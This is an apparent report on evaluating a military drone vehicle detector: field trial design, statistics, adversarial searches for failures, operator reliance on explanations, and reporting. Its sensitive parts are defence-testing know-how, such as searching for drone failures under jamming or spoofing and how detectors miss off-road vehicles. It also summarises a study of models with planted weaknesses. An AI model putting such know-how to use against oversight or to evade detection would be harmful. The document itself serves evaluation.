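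The guidebook advises running the system's actual software on its intended processors, since any substitute may miss important failures. It also notes that existing methods for checking a simulation against a few live tests can't validate it in regions where there are no live data and the system's response may be highly nonlinear. If the developer built the simulation from flights over roads, nobody knows how realistic its fields are, so the live trial will test the simulation as well as the detector.

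The team can now write down its main prediction, which is that the detector will find about 70% of vehicles parked 50 metres from the nearest road, compared with 90% of the same vehicles parked on the road. A trial that rules out a drop of 20 percentage points would refute that prediction. The suspicion also implies that the detector will raise more false alarms over empty roads than over empty fields. The team can test this cheaply because the test needs no vehicles.

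### How many trials the comparison needs

The required number of trials depends mainly on the size of the predicted drop. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, the approximate number in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that the team would report a difference 5% of the time if none existed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the predicted drop if it is real. For 90% and 70%, this gives

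7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 59.

The team should plan for about 60 independent trials on roads and 60 off them.

| Predicted detection off the road | Trials needed in each condition |
|---|---|
| 80% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 60 |
| 50% | About 20 |

Without the edited images and the simulation, the team would have had to guess which row applied.

The two trials in each pair should be as alike as possible apart from the road. A drone flies past a truck twice at the same height, once with the truck parked on the road and once with it 50 metres into the field, facing the same way. A coin toss decides which position comes first, so that changing light doesn't favour either one. Sixty pairs make 120 passes, which take 20 hours at ten minutes each. That is feasible for a small drone but probably not for a fighter aircraft.

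Matching can also reduce the number of trials. The number of pairs needed depends on how often the detector finds the vehicle in one position but misses it in the other. If it finds the vehicle only on the road in 22% of pairs and only off the road in 2%, the detection rates still differ by 20 percentage points, but about 45 pairs are enough.

Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in 54 of the 60 passes on roads and 41 of the 60 off them. It finds the vehicle only on the road in 15 pairs and only off the road in two. If the road made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the result supports the prediction.

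Matched pairs are somewhat artificial, since an enemy crew wouldn't move its truck 50 metres to create one. An operational test should let the opposing side park as it would in war, so the team can fly the matched pairs beforehand. The operational test then needs to include enough vehicles away from roads to show whether the weakness also harms real missions.

### Why video frames are not separate trials

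At 30 images a second, a ten-second pass gives 300 images of the same truck. The images also share the background, the weather and the angle of the sun, so if the detector misses the truck in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. The pass therefore provides less evidence than 300 independent trials would.

Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A group of *m* images carries about as much information as

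*m* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. With 300 images and a *ρ* of 0.5, the answer is about two. Twenty such passes produce 6,000 images but only about 40 independent results. With a detection rate of 90%, a team that counted every image would report a margin of error of 0.8 points, when the true margin is about nine.

A safer method is to score each pass once, for example by whether the detector reports the vehicle before the drone passes overhead. Even then, passes may resemble one another. If the team flies five pairs at each of 12 sites, the five off-road passes at one site share the same grass and soil. With a *ρ* of 0.2 within sites, 60 off-road passes provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. Matching removes some of this effect from the comparison, because a hazy day lowers both results in a pair, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform on kinds of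 ground the team never visited. Adding sites is usually more informative than adding passes at the same sites.

### Searching for weak spots

A random sample of conditions is a poor way to investigate a rare one. Vehicles away from roads appear in 5% of the exercise images. If random trials have the same mix, the chance that 20 of them include no such vehicle is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A single off-road trial would provide little evidence either. If 5% of trials are off-road and the detector still finds 70% of the vehicles in them, the chance that 20 random trials include no off-road miss is (1 − 0.05 × 0.3)²⁰, or about 74%. A team would need about 1,200 random trials to get 60 off-road ones.

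The team can cite the Department of Defense manual on operational testing to justify asking for targeted trials instead. The manual allows test agencies to judge a dataset by whether it contains the same combinations of features as the operating environment. Images showing vehicles but no roads make up 5% of the exercise data but 40% of the images from the new region, so the exercise data fall short on that measure.

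If the team does not suspect a particular weakness, it can use a sequential search, in which each result determines the next test. Suppose a simulated detector finds a truck from 100 metres up and misses it from 420. The software tries 260 metres, then keeps halving the interval in which the result changes. Four halvings locate the change to within 20 metres. This takes six tests, including the first two, while a grid with 20-metre spacing would take 17. The difference grows when several conditions vary together.

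Halving works only if there is a single boundary, but a neural network may fail in scattered patches. Practical tools therefore combine local search with new starting points spread across the whole range. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends such tools to find regions where a model's output changes rapidly, and suggests using those regions to choose where to test live. One of its examples, the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, models how a scenario's settings relate to the system's performance, without modelling the software inside.

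An adversarial search goes further and looks for the worst result it can find. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) describes OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches for failures in automated driving systems. Its developers validated it on emergency braking in two simulators, in one case working with the car-parts company DENSO. The white paper argues that the same method could find failures in a drone's navigation or target identification if it looked for the effects of jamming or spoofing instead of near-collisions. This is plausible because the search treats the system as a black box, but success with emergency braking doesn't show that the available drone simulations are good enough.

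Internal evidence can make a search more efficient. The team could start at the conditions where saliency maps highlight the ground, or let the software minimise the share of the highlighted area that lies on the vehicle. That share changes gradually while the detector still gives the right answer, so it can guide the search before the first failure. The team still has to confirm that the detector fails at the points the search selects.

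### Separating real failures from lucky finds

A search that tries many conditions will find some apparent failures by chance. Suppose the detector finds 90% of vehicles in every condition, and the software tries 100 conditions five times each. In about eight of them, the detector will miss at least two of the five vehicles, which looks like a detection rate of 60% or worse. The team should run fresh trials in the selected conditions and estimate the detection rate from those trials alone.

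Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. If a team divides its trials into ten batches, applies an ordinary 5% test after each batch and stops at the first significant result, its chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. Sequential tests avoid this by working like a bet against the claim that the system is sound. Suppose the claim is that the detector misses no more than 10% of vehicles in any condition, but the team suspects that it misses 30% in some conditions. The team starts with one unit of imaginary money. Each miss multiplies it by 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each detection by 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

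If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The team can therefore check the total after every trial, use the results to choose the next condition, and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Five misses in the first 14 trials would bring the total to about 25. The one-in-20 limit assumes that no shared cause, such as one badly hidden truck, links the results of different trials.

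*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests more elaborate versions of this idea on simulated models answering science questions. Some models had a planted weakness in chemistry, mostly at higher education levels, and others had none. The best adaptive method was more likely to find the weakness than audits with a plan fixed in advance, and no method exceeded its permitted rate of false alarms. The fixed audits often passed models that had the weakness. Such a pass is correct for the questions asked, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence of general robustness. The experiment used semi-synthetic data and only a few categories, so the adaptive method's advantage could be smaller in a field trial with dozens of conditions.

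### Estimating average performance

Trials aimed at a weak spot make the detector look worse than it is in ordinary use. In the matched trial, it found 95 of 120 vehicles, or 79%. The team chose to put half of the vehicles off the road, so this figure does not represent performance at any real location. To estimate that, the team weights the detection rate in each condition by how often the condition occurs at the location.

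| Place | Share of vehicles off the road | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise area | 10% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 68% ≈ 88% |
| Matched trial | 50% | 79% |
| New region | 80% | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 68% ≈ 73% |

The army required 80% in the new region. The trial showed that the detector is weaker off the road, but not that it fails the requirement, since the estimate of 73% has a margin of about plus or minus ten points. The team needs more off-road trials to determine whether it fails, because off-road results have most of the weight in the estimate.

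The same weighting works with many conditions if the team selected each with a known probability. If a condition makes up 5% of missions but half of the trials, each of its trials gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and each remaining trial gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. An adversarial search usually has no such probabilities because each new condition depends on the last failure, and the search may never include ordinary conditions. The team should leave its results out of the average and list them separately as failures found.

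Live trials are expensive, so the temptation to combine all available data is strong. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation*, report developing Bayesian methods that combine data from contractors, developmental tests, simulation and operational tests. In a simple version, the analyst gives less weight to the less realistic data. At a weight of 5%, 400 simulated passes would count as 20 live ones. The analyst has to choose the weight by judgement, and no weight corrects the bias that arises when a search selects simulated passes because the detector failed in them.

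### Protecting the independent test dataset

If a team runs its search on the independent test dataset, the images withheld from the developer, that dataset can no longer serve as an independent test. A team under time pressure may want to do this because these images are often the most realistic it has. A search that tries hundreds of cues on the same images will eventually find some that matter only in those images. If the developer then retrains the detector to remove the reported failures, the new version's score on those images will improve even if its performance elsewhere doesn't. This can happen even if the developer never receives the images, because a list of failures may reveal enough about them.

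The Department of Defense manual distinguishes this independent dataset from an ordinary test dataset, which testers and developers share. The shared data and the simulation are the right place to search for weaknesses. The team can then use the independent images once, to check a prediction it has already written down, and report the result whether or not it confirms the prediction. Under the manual, the independent dataset is also expected to grow over time, so the team can replace images whose contents have become known.

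### Reading the combined results

When the image edits and the trial both point to a weakness, as in this example, the team has good evidence of a real problem but should still check the cause. The detector may miss vehicles in fields because it relies on the look of a road, or because tall grass hides their wheels, which would make any detector find fewer of them. The false alarms support the first explanation, because tall grass can't make the detector report vehicles on empty roads. The team could also lay a strip of track matting under a truck in the field. If detection returns to about 90%, the detector was relying on the look of a road. The remedy depends on the cause, since more training images of vehicles in fields should help if the detector relies on roads, while a camera angle that shows more of the vehicle might help if grass is hiding the wheels.

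Suppose instead that the trial shows no failure, with 54 detections on roads and 53 off them. The difference is about two percentage points, with a margin of roughly 11, so the result rules out the predicted drop of 20 points but not one of ten. The edits may have confused the detector in a way that the control patch didn't reveal. The detector may also need the road only when the vehicle is small or blurred, and the drone may have flown too low for vehicles to look that way. Before dropping the concern, the team should check whether the trial included the conditions in which the edits had the largest effect.

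It should also avoid reporting just "no significant difference". If the team considered its concern 70% likely to be right before a trial with 80% power, the chance that it is right after a non-significant result is

0.7 × 0.2 / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.95) ≈ 33%.

A reader who takes such a result to mean that the system lacks the suspected weakness would be wrong roughly one time in three. The counts and their margin are more informative.

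The trial may also reveal a failure that no internal tool suggested. If the detector misses trucks in the late afternoon, the failure counts against the system whether or not anybody can explain it. The cause may lie outside the model, such as glare from the low sun in the lens. If the drone recorded its images, the team can run them through the same version of the detector on the ground. If the misses recur, the tools from the earlier sections can help find out why. If they don't, the team should look at the processor, the data link and the rest of the aircraft. The team should also add this case to its record of how often its tools miss real faults, because it lowers the value of every "clear" result those tools have given.

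### How much weight internal evidence deserves

One view is that behavioural trials should decide whether a system is fit for use and that internal tools should only diagnose failures. A commander needs a detector that finds vehicles, whatever features it uses. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with operational performance. The warning is about metrics in general, but it applies at least as much to saliency maps, which are further removed from the mission than an accuracy score. Internal tools can also be wrong, as in the calibration example, where most of the flagged models were sound. A programme with poor trial results might also use a reassuring saliency map to dismiss them.

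The main reply is that some conditions cannot be included in any trial. *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022), a set of slides from the Pentagon's AI office, acknowledges that testers can try only a fraction of an AI system's operating space and that generalising from the results is difficult. An army cannot rehearse over enemy territory and may not be able to reproduce the enemy's newest jammer or decoy, so it will have to extrapolate. If it knows that the detector relies on roads, it has reason to distrust the detector in every roadless region, including those where the detector has never flown.

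Behavioural testing can use simulation to cover many of these conditions, but a simulation is hardest to check where nobody has live data. Internal evidence has a similar weakness, because a saliency map made from images of grassland shows only what the detector does on grassland. Its usefulness in unfamiliar conditions depends largely on whether the same features still drive the output there. That seems likely for a large, plain cue such as a road and much less certain for a fine texture.

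This supports giving internal evidence more weight as a warning than as reassurance. If it confirms that the detector depends on roads, evaluators have good reason to add trials, or to restrict the detector's use where trials are impossible. Maps that reveal no problem are a poor reason to approve it for those places, since the detector may rely on something nobody thought to check. Neither finding should outweigh a well-run trial in the conditions that the trial covered.

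Experience can't yet settle the dispute, because there appears to be no public defence case in which examining a model's internals changed a trial. The guidebook on autonomous systems recommends using boundary searches to choose live tests, but those searches rely on outputs, and the guidebook describes no programme where an explanation of the model led to a new trial. Researchers have shown that radar classifiers rely on background clutter, but they used published datasets, not a test range. Classified reports may contain cases where internal findings changed a trial. An armed force could also produce the evidence by planting different shortcuts in a dozen detectors and giving two teams equal flying hours to find them, but giving only one team tools to examine the models' internals.

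## Testing whether operators can predict and interpret the system

The tools described so far help a tester find out why a model produced an output. When the vehicle detector reports a truck, an operator only has to decide whether to act on the report, but may have just ten seconds. A tester who sees a saliency map highlight the road can spend a week editing images to find out whether the detector depends on it. The operator has no time for that and may take the highlighted road as a sign that the detector is using the right part of the image. Even a faithful explanation can therefore be useless to a crew. An unfaithful map can also do harm by making a false report of a truck look well founded, for example if it neatly outlines a boulder.

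The team also has to test the operators, because examining the model won't show how people use an explanation. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires agencies to evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, but lets the agencies design the trial.

### A trial with seeded errors

Suppose the army is deciding whether to show saliency maps to drone crews. The test team picks 100 short clips from earlier flights and keeps the detector's real output for each, "vehicle" or "no vehicle". The detector is right on 80 clips and wrong on 20. Those 20 are seeded errors, which the team includes on purpose without telling the operators which clips they are. The team should use the detector's real mistakes and the maps the tool produced for them, because crews would never see invented ones in the field.

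The operators do three tasks:

1. They watch a separate set of clips without the detector's answers and predict what it will report for each.
2. They watch the 100 clips with the detector's answers and accept or reject each one.
3. They fly a simulated mission in which the detector starts to fail partway through, for instance because the drone leaves the roads behind. The team records when they notice and begin searching for themselves.

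An operator can score well on the prediction task without knowing any of the detector's weaknesses. If the detector is right 80% of the time, an operator who always expects it to be right can score 80%. The team should include as many failures as successes in the task, or count separately how many of the failures the operator predicted.

The team randomly assigns operators to groups to isolate the effect of the maps. One group sees only the detector's answers, another also sees its confidence scores, and a third sees answers, scores and maps. A fourth group could see answers, scores and outlines from an edge filter, which doesn't use the model. If that group accepts as many wrong answers as the group with real maps, operators are probably persuaded by seeing a picture, regardless of what it shows.

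The team also has to decide whether operators give their own answer before they see the detector's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and in 20 of them participants answered first. This order lets the team see which answers the advice changed. But it makes people think before they see the advice, which a busy crew may not do, so the team should repeat part of the trial in the order crews will use in the field.

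### Reliance, response time and workload

The team needs at least four measures:

- **Correct reliance** is the share of the system's right recommendations that the operator accepts. The rest are cases of under-reliance.
- **Over-reliance** is the share of its wrong recommendations that she accepts.
- **Response time** runs from the moment a recommendation appears to the operator's decision, or from the start of a fault to her reaction.
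- **Workload** is the mental effort the job takes. The team can ask operators to rate it on a standard questionnaire, such as NASA's Task Load Index, and can also give them a second job, such as answering radio calls, and count the calls they miss.

The manual also lists response time and workload, but it defines them as how fast the system responds and how much work it can handle. A team that follows these definitions could finish the trial without measuring the crew's effort.

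Even a helpful explanation may take too long to read. Suppose recommendations arrive every ten seconds, and a crew takes seven seconds to decide without a map and 11 with one. The crew keeps up without maps, but with them it needs 1,100 seconds to handle 100 recommendations that arrive over about 1,000 seconds, so it ends the run about ten behind.

Asking operators how much they trust the system is easier than running these tests, but it measures their attitude rather than how they rely on the system. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. An operator may also trust a system because it tends to agree with her. A trust rating doesn't show whether she accepted the right recommendations and rejected the wrong ones. The team can still collect ratings, since a crew that says it distrusts a system but accepts every recommendation may not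 have time to check them.

### When more acceptance means worse decisions

Suppose the trial produces the following results for one crew without maps and another with them.

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| All recommendations accepted | 82 | 92 |
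| Correct decisions | 72 + 10 = 82 | 76 + 4 = 80 |

The crew with maps made two fewer correct decisions, even though a supplier could truthfully report that explanations raised acceptance from 82% to 92%. The crew was right 80 times, no better than if it had accepted every recommendation without looking. The maps made it worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between its acceptance rates for the two shrank from 40 percentage points to 15.

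The result depends on the accuracy of the system. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are right, *r* is correct reliance and *o* is over-reliance, the share of correct decisions is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

With the same crews and a detector that is right 90% of the time, the share would be 86% without maps and 87.5% with them. The maps raise the share only when *a* exceeds about 86%. A team that seeds more errors than the detector makes in the field should therefore use the field accuracy in this formula instead of reporting the raw score. The calculation assumes that crews behave the same way when errors are rarer, which may not be true.

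Errors also differ in severity. The maps prevented four wrong rejections and caused six wrong acceptances. If a wrong acceptance sends a missile at an empty road, the maps do more harm than good at either accuracy.

One crew in each condition is far too few. Detecting a real difference between overall scores of 82% and 80% would take about 6,000 independent decisions in each condition, by the sample-size formula used for the field trial. Detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 80% would take only 36 decisions on wrong recommendations. Decisions by the same crew resemble one another, so if the correlation within a crew is 0.2, its 20 decisions on wrong recommendations provide about as much information as four independent ones. The team would then need about nine crews in each condition to detect that rise. It should plan the trial around over-reliance, because measuring small changes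 in the overall score would take too many decisions.

### How seldom researchers test explanations on people

Few developers of explanation tools test them with people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, covers 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability, of which 128, or 0.7%, reported a human study of any kind.

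*Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (2025), by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how researchers support their claims about explainability in papers on recommendation systems. It found five approaches: case studies, comparisons with other systems, tuning of the model's settings, surveys and operational evaluations. Researchers strongly favoured checks of correctness (whether they had built the system to their own specification) over checks of effectiveness (whether it works as intended in real use). They also used "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. CSET doesn't claim that the pattern holds in other fields, but a military buyer should still ask any supplier who calls a system explainable which of these checks it ran.

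### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA ran the largest defence effort on this question from 2017 to 2021. It funded 11 teams to build systems that could produce explanations of their output, and another team to study the psychology of explanation. The intended users were people who act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst sorting through flagged videos or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle.

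*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes the plan for the trials, which the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw. People would do a task under four conditions: with explanations, with the same system but no explanations, with partial explanations, and with a leading system that couldn't provide explanations. The last condition matters because a developer may give up accuracy to make a model explainable, and comparing one system with and without explanations would not reveal that loss. The teams would measure the quality of the explanations, users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system's behaviour in new situations, how well they performed the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

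About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, though researchers supervised only about 1,900 of them. The rest worked alone, many through online job sites. The programme had planned to test all the teams on common problems but let each team choose its own, so nobody can combine the results into one estimate of how much explanations help. The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits every user.

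One set of experiments compared giving people saliency maps, bars showing the parts of an agent's expected reward, both, or neither. Some of the combinations had clear strengths, but none was best overall. The same line of research had more success with a routine modelled on the after-action review, the structured debrief that soldiers hold after an exercise. In a task closer to a tester's job than an operator's, people who followed the routine found more of an AI's reasoning flaws than people who didn't, and more of the flaws they reported were real.

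### Does a person with an explanation beat the system alone?

Many studies report that explanations make people more accurate. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that the AI in these studies was much better at the task than the people were, so anything that led people to agree with it raised their score. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people helped by the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%, so using the AI alone would have been the most accurate option.

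Bansal and colleagues therefore picked tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They had 1,626 online workers judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer law-school logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% when the words behind the AI's answer were also highlighted, which is not a significant change. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

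The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as in the example of the two crews. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews unaided, and seeing such obvious mistakes may have made them wary.

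Bansal and colleagues also tried showing evidence for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting a recommendation doesn't tell a person which answer is right. Participants' opinions of the AI were again a poor guide to whether it made them more accurate. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw explanations written by a person found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate.

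Most other experiments found that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, but results differ on how much explanations help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations based on rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including the incorrect ones. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies found that measures such as explanations improved reliance, five found that they worsened it, and six found no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so their results may not hold for trained crews.

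### Studies of cadets and drone alerts

There is less evidence from military users. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After giving a first answer, cadets received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young members of the public from an earlier survey in nine countries.

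When the AI's advice was wrong and the aircraft's features were visible, cadets followed it in about 8% of cases and the public in about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. The comparison can't show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets were much better at the task and the surveys took place three years apart. Cadets got 77% right in practice, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing.

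Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44% to 45% of trials. That figure may be too high because the cadets' rate seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The rate covers 516 trials, close to the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If matching rounds were included, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

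The experiment tested how people respond to information about how much testing an adviser has had, which a test team can supply, but it did not test explanations. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to test results is sensible in real life, although in this experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people accept more wrong advice from a consistently accurate system than from one whose accuracy varies. A trial with 20 errors in 100 may therefore understate how much a crew would over-rely on a detector that errs once in 50.

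In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested explanations for software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the study does not describe them as military operators. Each participant checked 20 alerts, six of them deliberately wrong, with no explanation, with a dashboard of charts, or with a chatbot that answered questions about the same evidence.

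| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Made a correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved decisions here, but accepting all 20 alerts would have scored 70%, because 14 of them were right. People without explanations scored lower than that, and people with the chatbot scored about the same. If people simply accepted or rejected each alert, the averages imply that they accepted about 11 of the 14 right alerts without explanations and about 13 with either the dashboard or the chatbot. They accepted about four of the six wrong alerts without explanations or with the dashboard, and nearly five with the chatbot. Explanations therefore led people to accept more of the right alerts but did not help them catch more errors.

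Nguyen and colleagues conclude that fluent answers may encourage over-reliance. The drop from 57% to 11% supports this, but with only 19 people in each group and large differences between them, the gap between the dashboard and the chatbot could be due to chance. Stated trust was nearly identical, at 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the chatbot, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the gap. The researchers also chose the alerts so that the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was correct. This made people use the explanations, but it removed the cue that had worked best in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

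### When explanations have helped

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together more accurate than either alone, and that an explanation should be judged by whether it lets the person verify the answer. For the vehicle detector, a box around the suspected truck with an enlarged view would meet this standard, because the operator can look for wheels herself. A saliency map shows her where the detector was sensitive, but she can't check this, and it doesn't establish whether a truck is there.

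Developers of language models face a similar choice between showing sources and giving only reasons. In a preliminary study by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), people answering factual questions with ChatGPT were less likely to rely on its wrong answers when it gave sources with useful information. They also treated contradictions within an explanation as a warning. The brigade's planning assistant could link each claim about the north bridge to the report it came from, so that a staff officer could check whether the engineers called the bridge intact. A paragraph of reasons without links gives her no report to check, and even true statements can mislead her if they accompany a wrong recommendation.

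Checking takes time, so crews also need to know which recommendations to check. Testers can pass on their finding that the detector is unreliable away from roads as a short warning in training or on the screen. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong answers in the trial, and 15 of the 80 right ones, come from ground without roads. A crew that accepts the other 70 answers will be right on 65. If it judges the remaining 30 clips itself and gets 85% of them right, it will make about 90 correct decisions in all, compared with 82 without maps and 80 with them. The team should add a group that receives only this warning to the trial, since crews may forget it or start to distrust the detector everywhere.

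## Reporting internal evidence and repeating the work after updates

A one-line warning on a display can tell a crew that the detector is unreliable away from roads. The official who decides whether to field the detector needs more information, because she has to weigh the weakness against the mission and can't repeat the tests herself. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing gives little guidance on presenting evidence from inside a model. Its paragraph on reporting is a single sentence that refers agencies to two other documents.

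### Writing a finding

A bad report might read: "Explainability analysis showed that the AI looks at roads instead of vehicles." The official can't tell from this which version the team examined, how large the effect is or whether anyone checked it in the field. The sentence also overstates the problem, since the detector found 41 of 60 trucks parked well away from any road.

A better report would begin: "Version 2.1 of the detector, as installed on the drone, found 54 of 60 trucks parked on roads and 41 of 60 parked 50 metres from a road. We estimate that it will find about 73% of vehicles in the new region, below the required 80%." The supporting details can follow in a table.

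| Part of the finding | Entry for the vehicle detector |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector relies partly on roads and misses more vehicles without them |
| Model version | 2.1, compressed for the drone, with a code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it |
| Tool and error rates | D-RISE maps; in calibration, the analyst flagged 18 of 20 models with planted shortcuts and 3 of 20 sound ones |
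| Intervention | Replacing the road with grass cut detections from 405 to 315 of 450; editing open ground cut them to 398 |
| Trial | 60 matched pairs; a drop of 22 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 34 if the pairs are independent |
| Conditions not covered | Night, snow, camouflage nets |

The verbs in the report should match the evidence. The team can write that a saliency map "highlighted" the road, or that an edit "reduced" detections. It should write that the model "relies on" the road only if changing the road changed the output.

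The tool's error rates matter most when it finds nothing, because a statement such as "we found no other shortcut" depends only on the tool and the analyst, whereas the road finding is by then also supported by edits and a trial. The report should add that the analyst missed 2 of 20 planted shortcuts and might miss a larger share of real ones.

The 2024 slides from the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, list a tool called Gradient that produces standard PowerPoint reports directly from test code. This saves time, but people often copy single slides into other briefings, so the counts and untested conditions should be on the same slide as the map. The finding may also need a higher classification than the detector, because an enemy who reads it would learn to avoid detection by parking in fields.

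### Claims, evidence and remaining doubts

The official has to combine this finding with many others about safety, security and performance. Claims-based assurance does this by dividing a broad claim about a system into narrower ones and linking each to its evidence. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, propose a version for the Department of Defense. Most of them worked in the department's AI office, but the paper is not department policy. The broadest claim in their framework is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. The people responsible must accept the argument for that claim before the system counts as assured.

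The framework does not set a required level of performance or risk. A team uses it to judge whether the known remaining risks, and the risk that people have misunderstood them, are acceptable. The team can make the risk of misunderstanding easier to see by recording a doubt beside each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 80% of vehicles on roads | 54 of 60 in the trial | The team flew only by day |
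| It finds at least 80% of vehicles off roads | 41 of 60, which counts against the claim | Passes at one site resemble one another, so the margin is wide |
| The same features drive its output in the new region as at the test sites | Road edits and maps on archive images from the region | A cue in fine texture could escape both |
| Crews check for themselves when no road is in view | A simulated mission with the warning on screen | Crews may forget the warning in combat |

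Internal evidence is most useful for the third claim, which extends the trial results to ground the drone has never flown over. Kapusta and colleagues also suggest that explanations can control some risks by helping users avoid mishaps. That benefit needs to be tested in a trial with operators before it can count as evidence.

The second claim fails, so the programme must either improve the detector or narrow its approved use. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes certifying a system for a few tasks first and adding others as it matures. The army might approve the detector only for watching roads while the developer improves its performance in fields. Crews would then have to understand that an empty road doesn't mean an empty area, because the detector isn't approved for finding trucks that have pulled into the trees.

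According to the guidebook, these arguments take considerable time and resources to build, and confidence in the whole argument is hard to calculate. Suppose the broad claim depends on five narrower ones, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If the same flawed set of images supports all of them, they may be true or false together, and the chance could be as high as 95%. A single figure for overall confidence would not show whether the claims rely on the same evidence, so the official should read the individual doubts.

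### What an update can change

All of this evidence describes one version of the model. Developers may retrain the detector on new images, compress it again or convert it for another processor, and testers may not be able to tell from its accuracy what changed. The vehicle-based and road-based detectors introduced at the start both score 90% on the 1,000 exercise images, but they give different answers on 180 of them, with each right on 90 that the other gets wrong. On 1,000 images from the new region, they would give different answers on 580.

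This comparison is a form of what the Department of Defense manual calls differential testing. It requires no labels, so a team can use any archive footage from the region. When the versions disagree, a person has to look at the image to see which is right.

A simplified detector shows how compression can do the same. It reports a vehicle when

0.7*v* + 0.3*r* > 0.5,

where *v* is 1 if a vehicle is present, *r* is 1 if a road is present, and each is otherwise 0. If compression rounds both weights to the nearest half, the left-hand side becomes 0.5*v* + 0.5*r*. Both versions report a vehicle on a road, and both stay silent over an empty road or empty ground. For a vehicle in a field, the original scores 0.7 and reports it, while the compressed version scores exactly 0.5 and misses it. A test set without vehicles in fields would give both versions 100%.

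Real compression is usually much finer. With 256 levels spread evenly between −1 and 1, rounding moves a weight by at most about 0.004. But a network may have millions of weights, and the small errors can add up more for some inputs than for others. Conversion can also change how the software resizes each image before the model receives it. Testers have to measure how much these changes affect a particular detector.

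Compression also limits which tools the team can use. A rounding step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and software for small processors often can't compute gradients. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients both rely on gradients, so they may describe only the uncompressed network. For the version on the drone, the team can use methods that need only the model's outputs, such as D-RISE or testing the model on edited images.

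Retraining a model can move information to other activations, so a probe trained on the old version may fail on the new one even if the new one represents roads just as clearly. The team should train a new probe for each retrained version and compare how accurately the probes detect the same concept.

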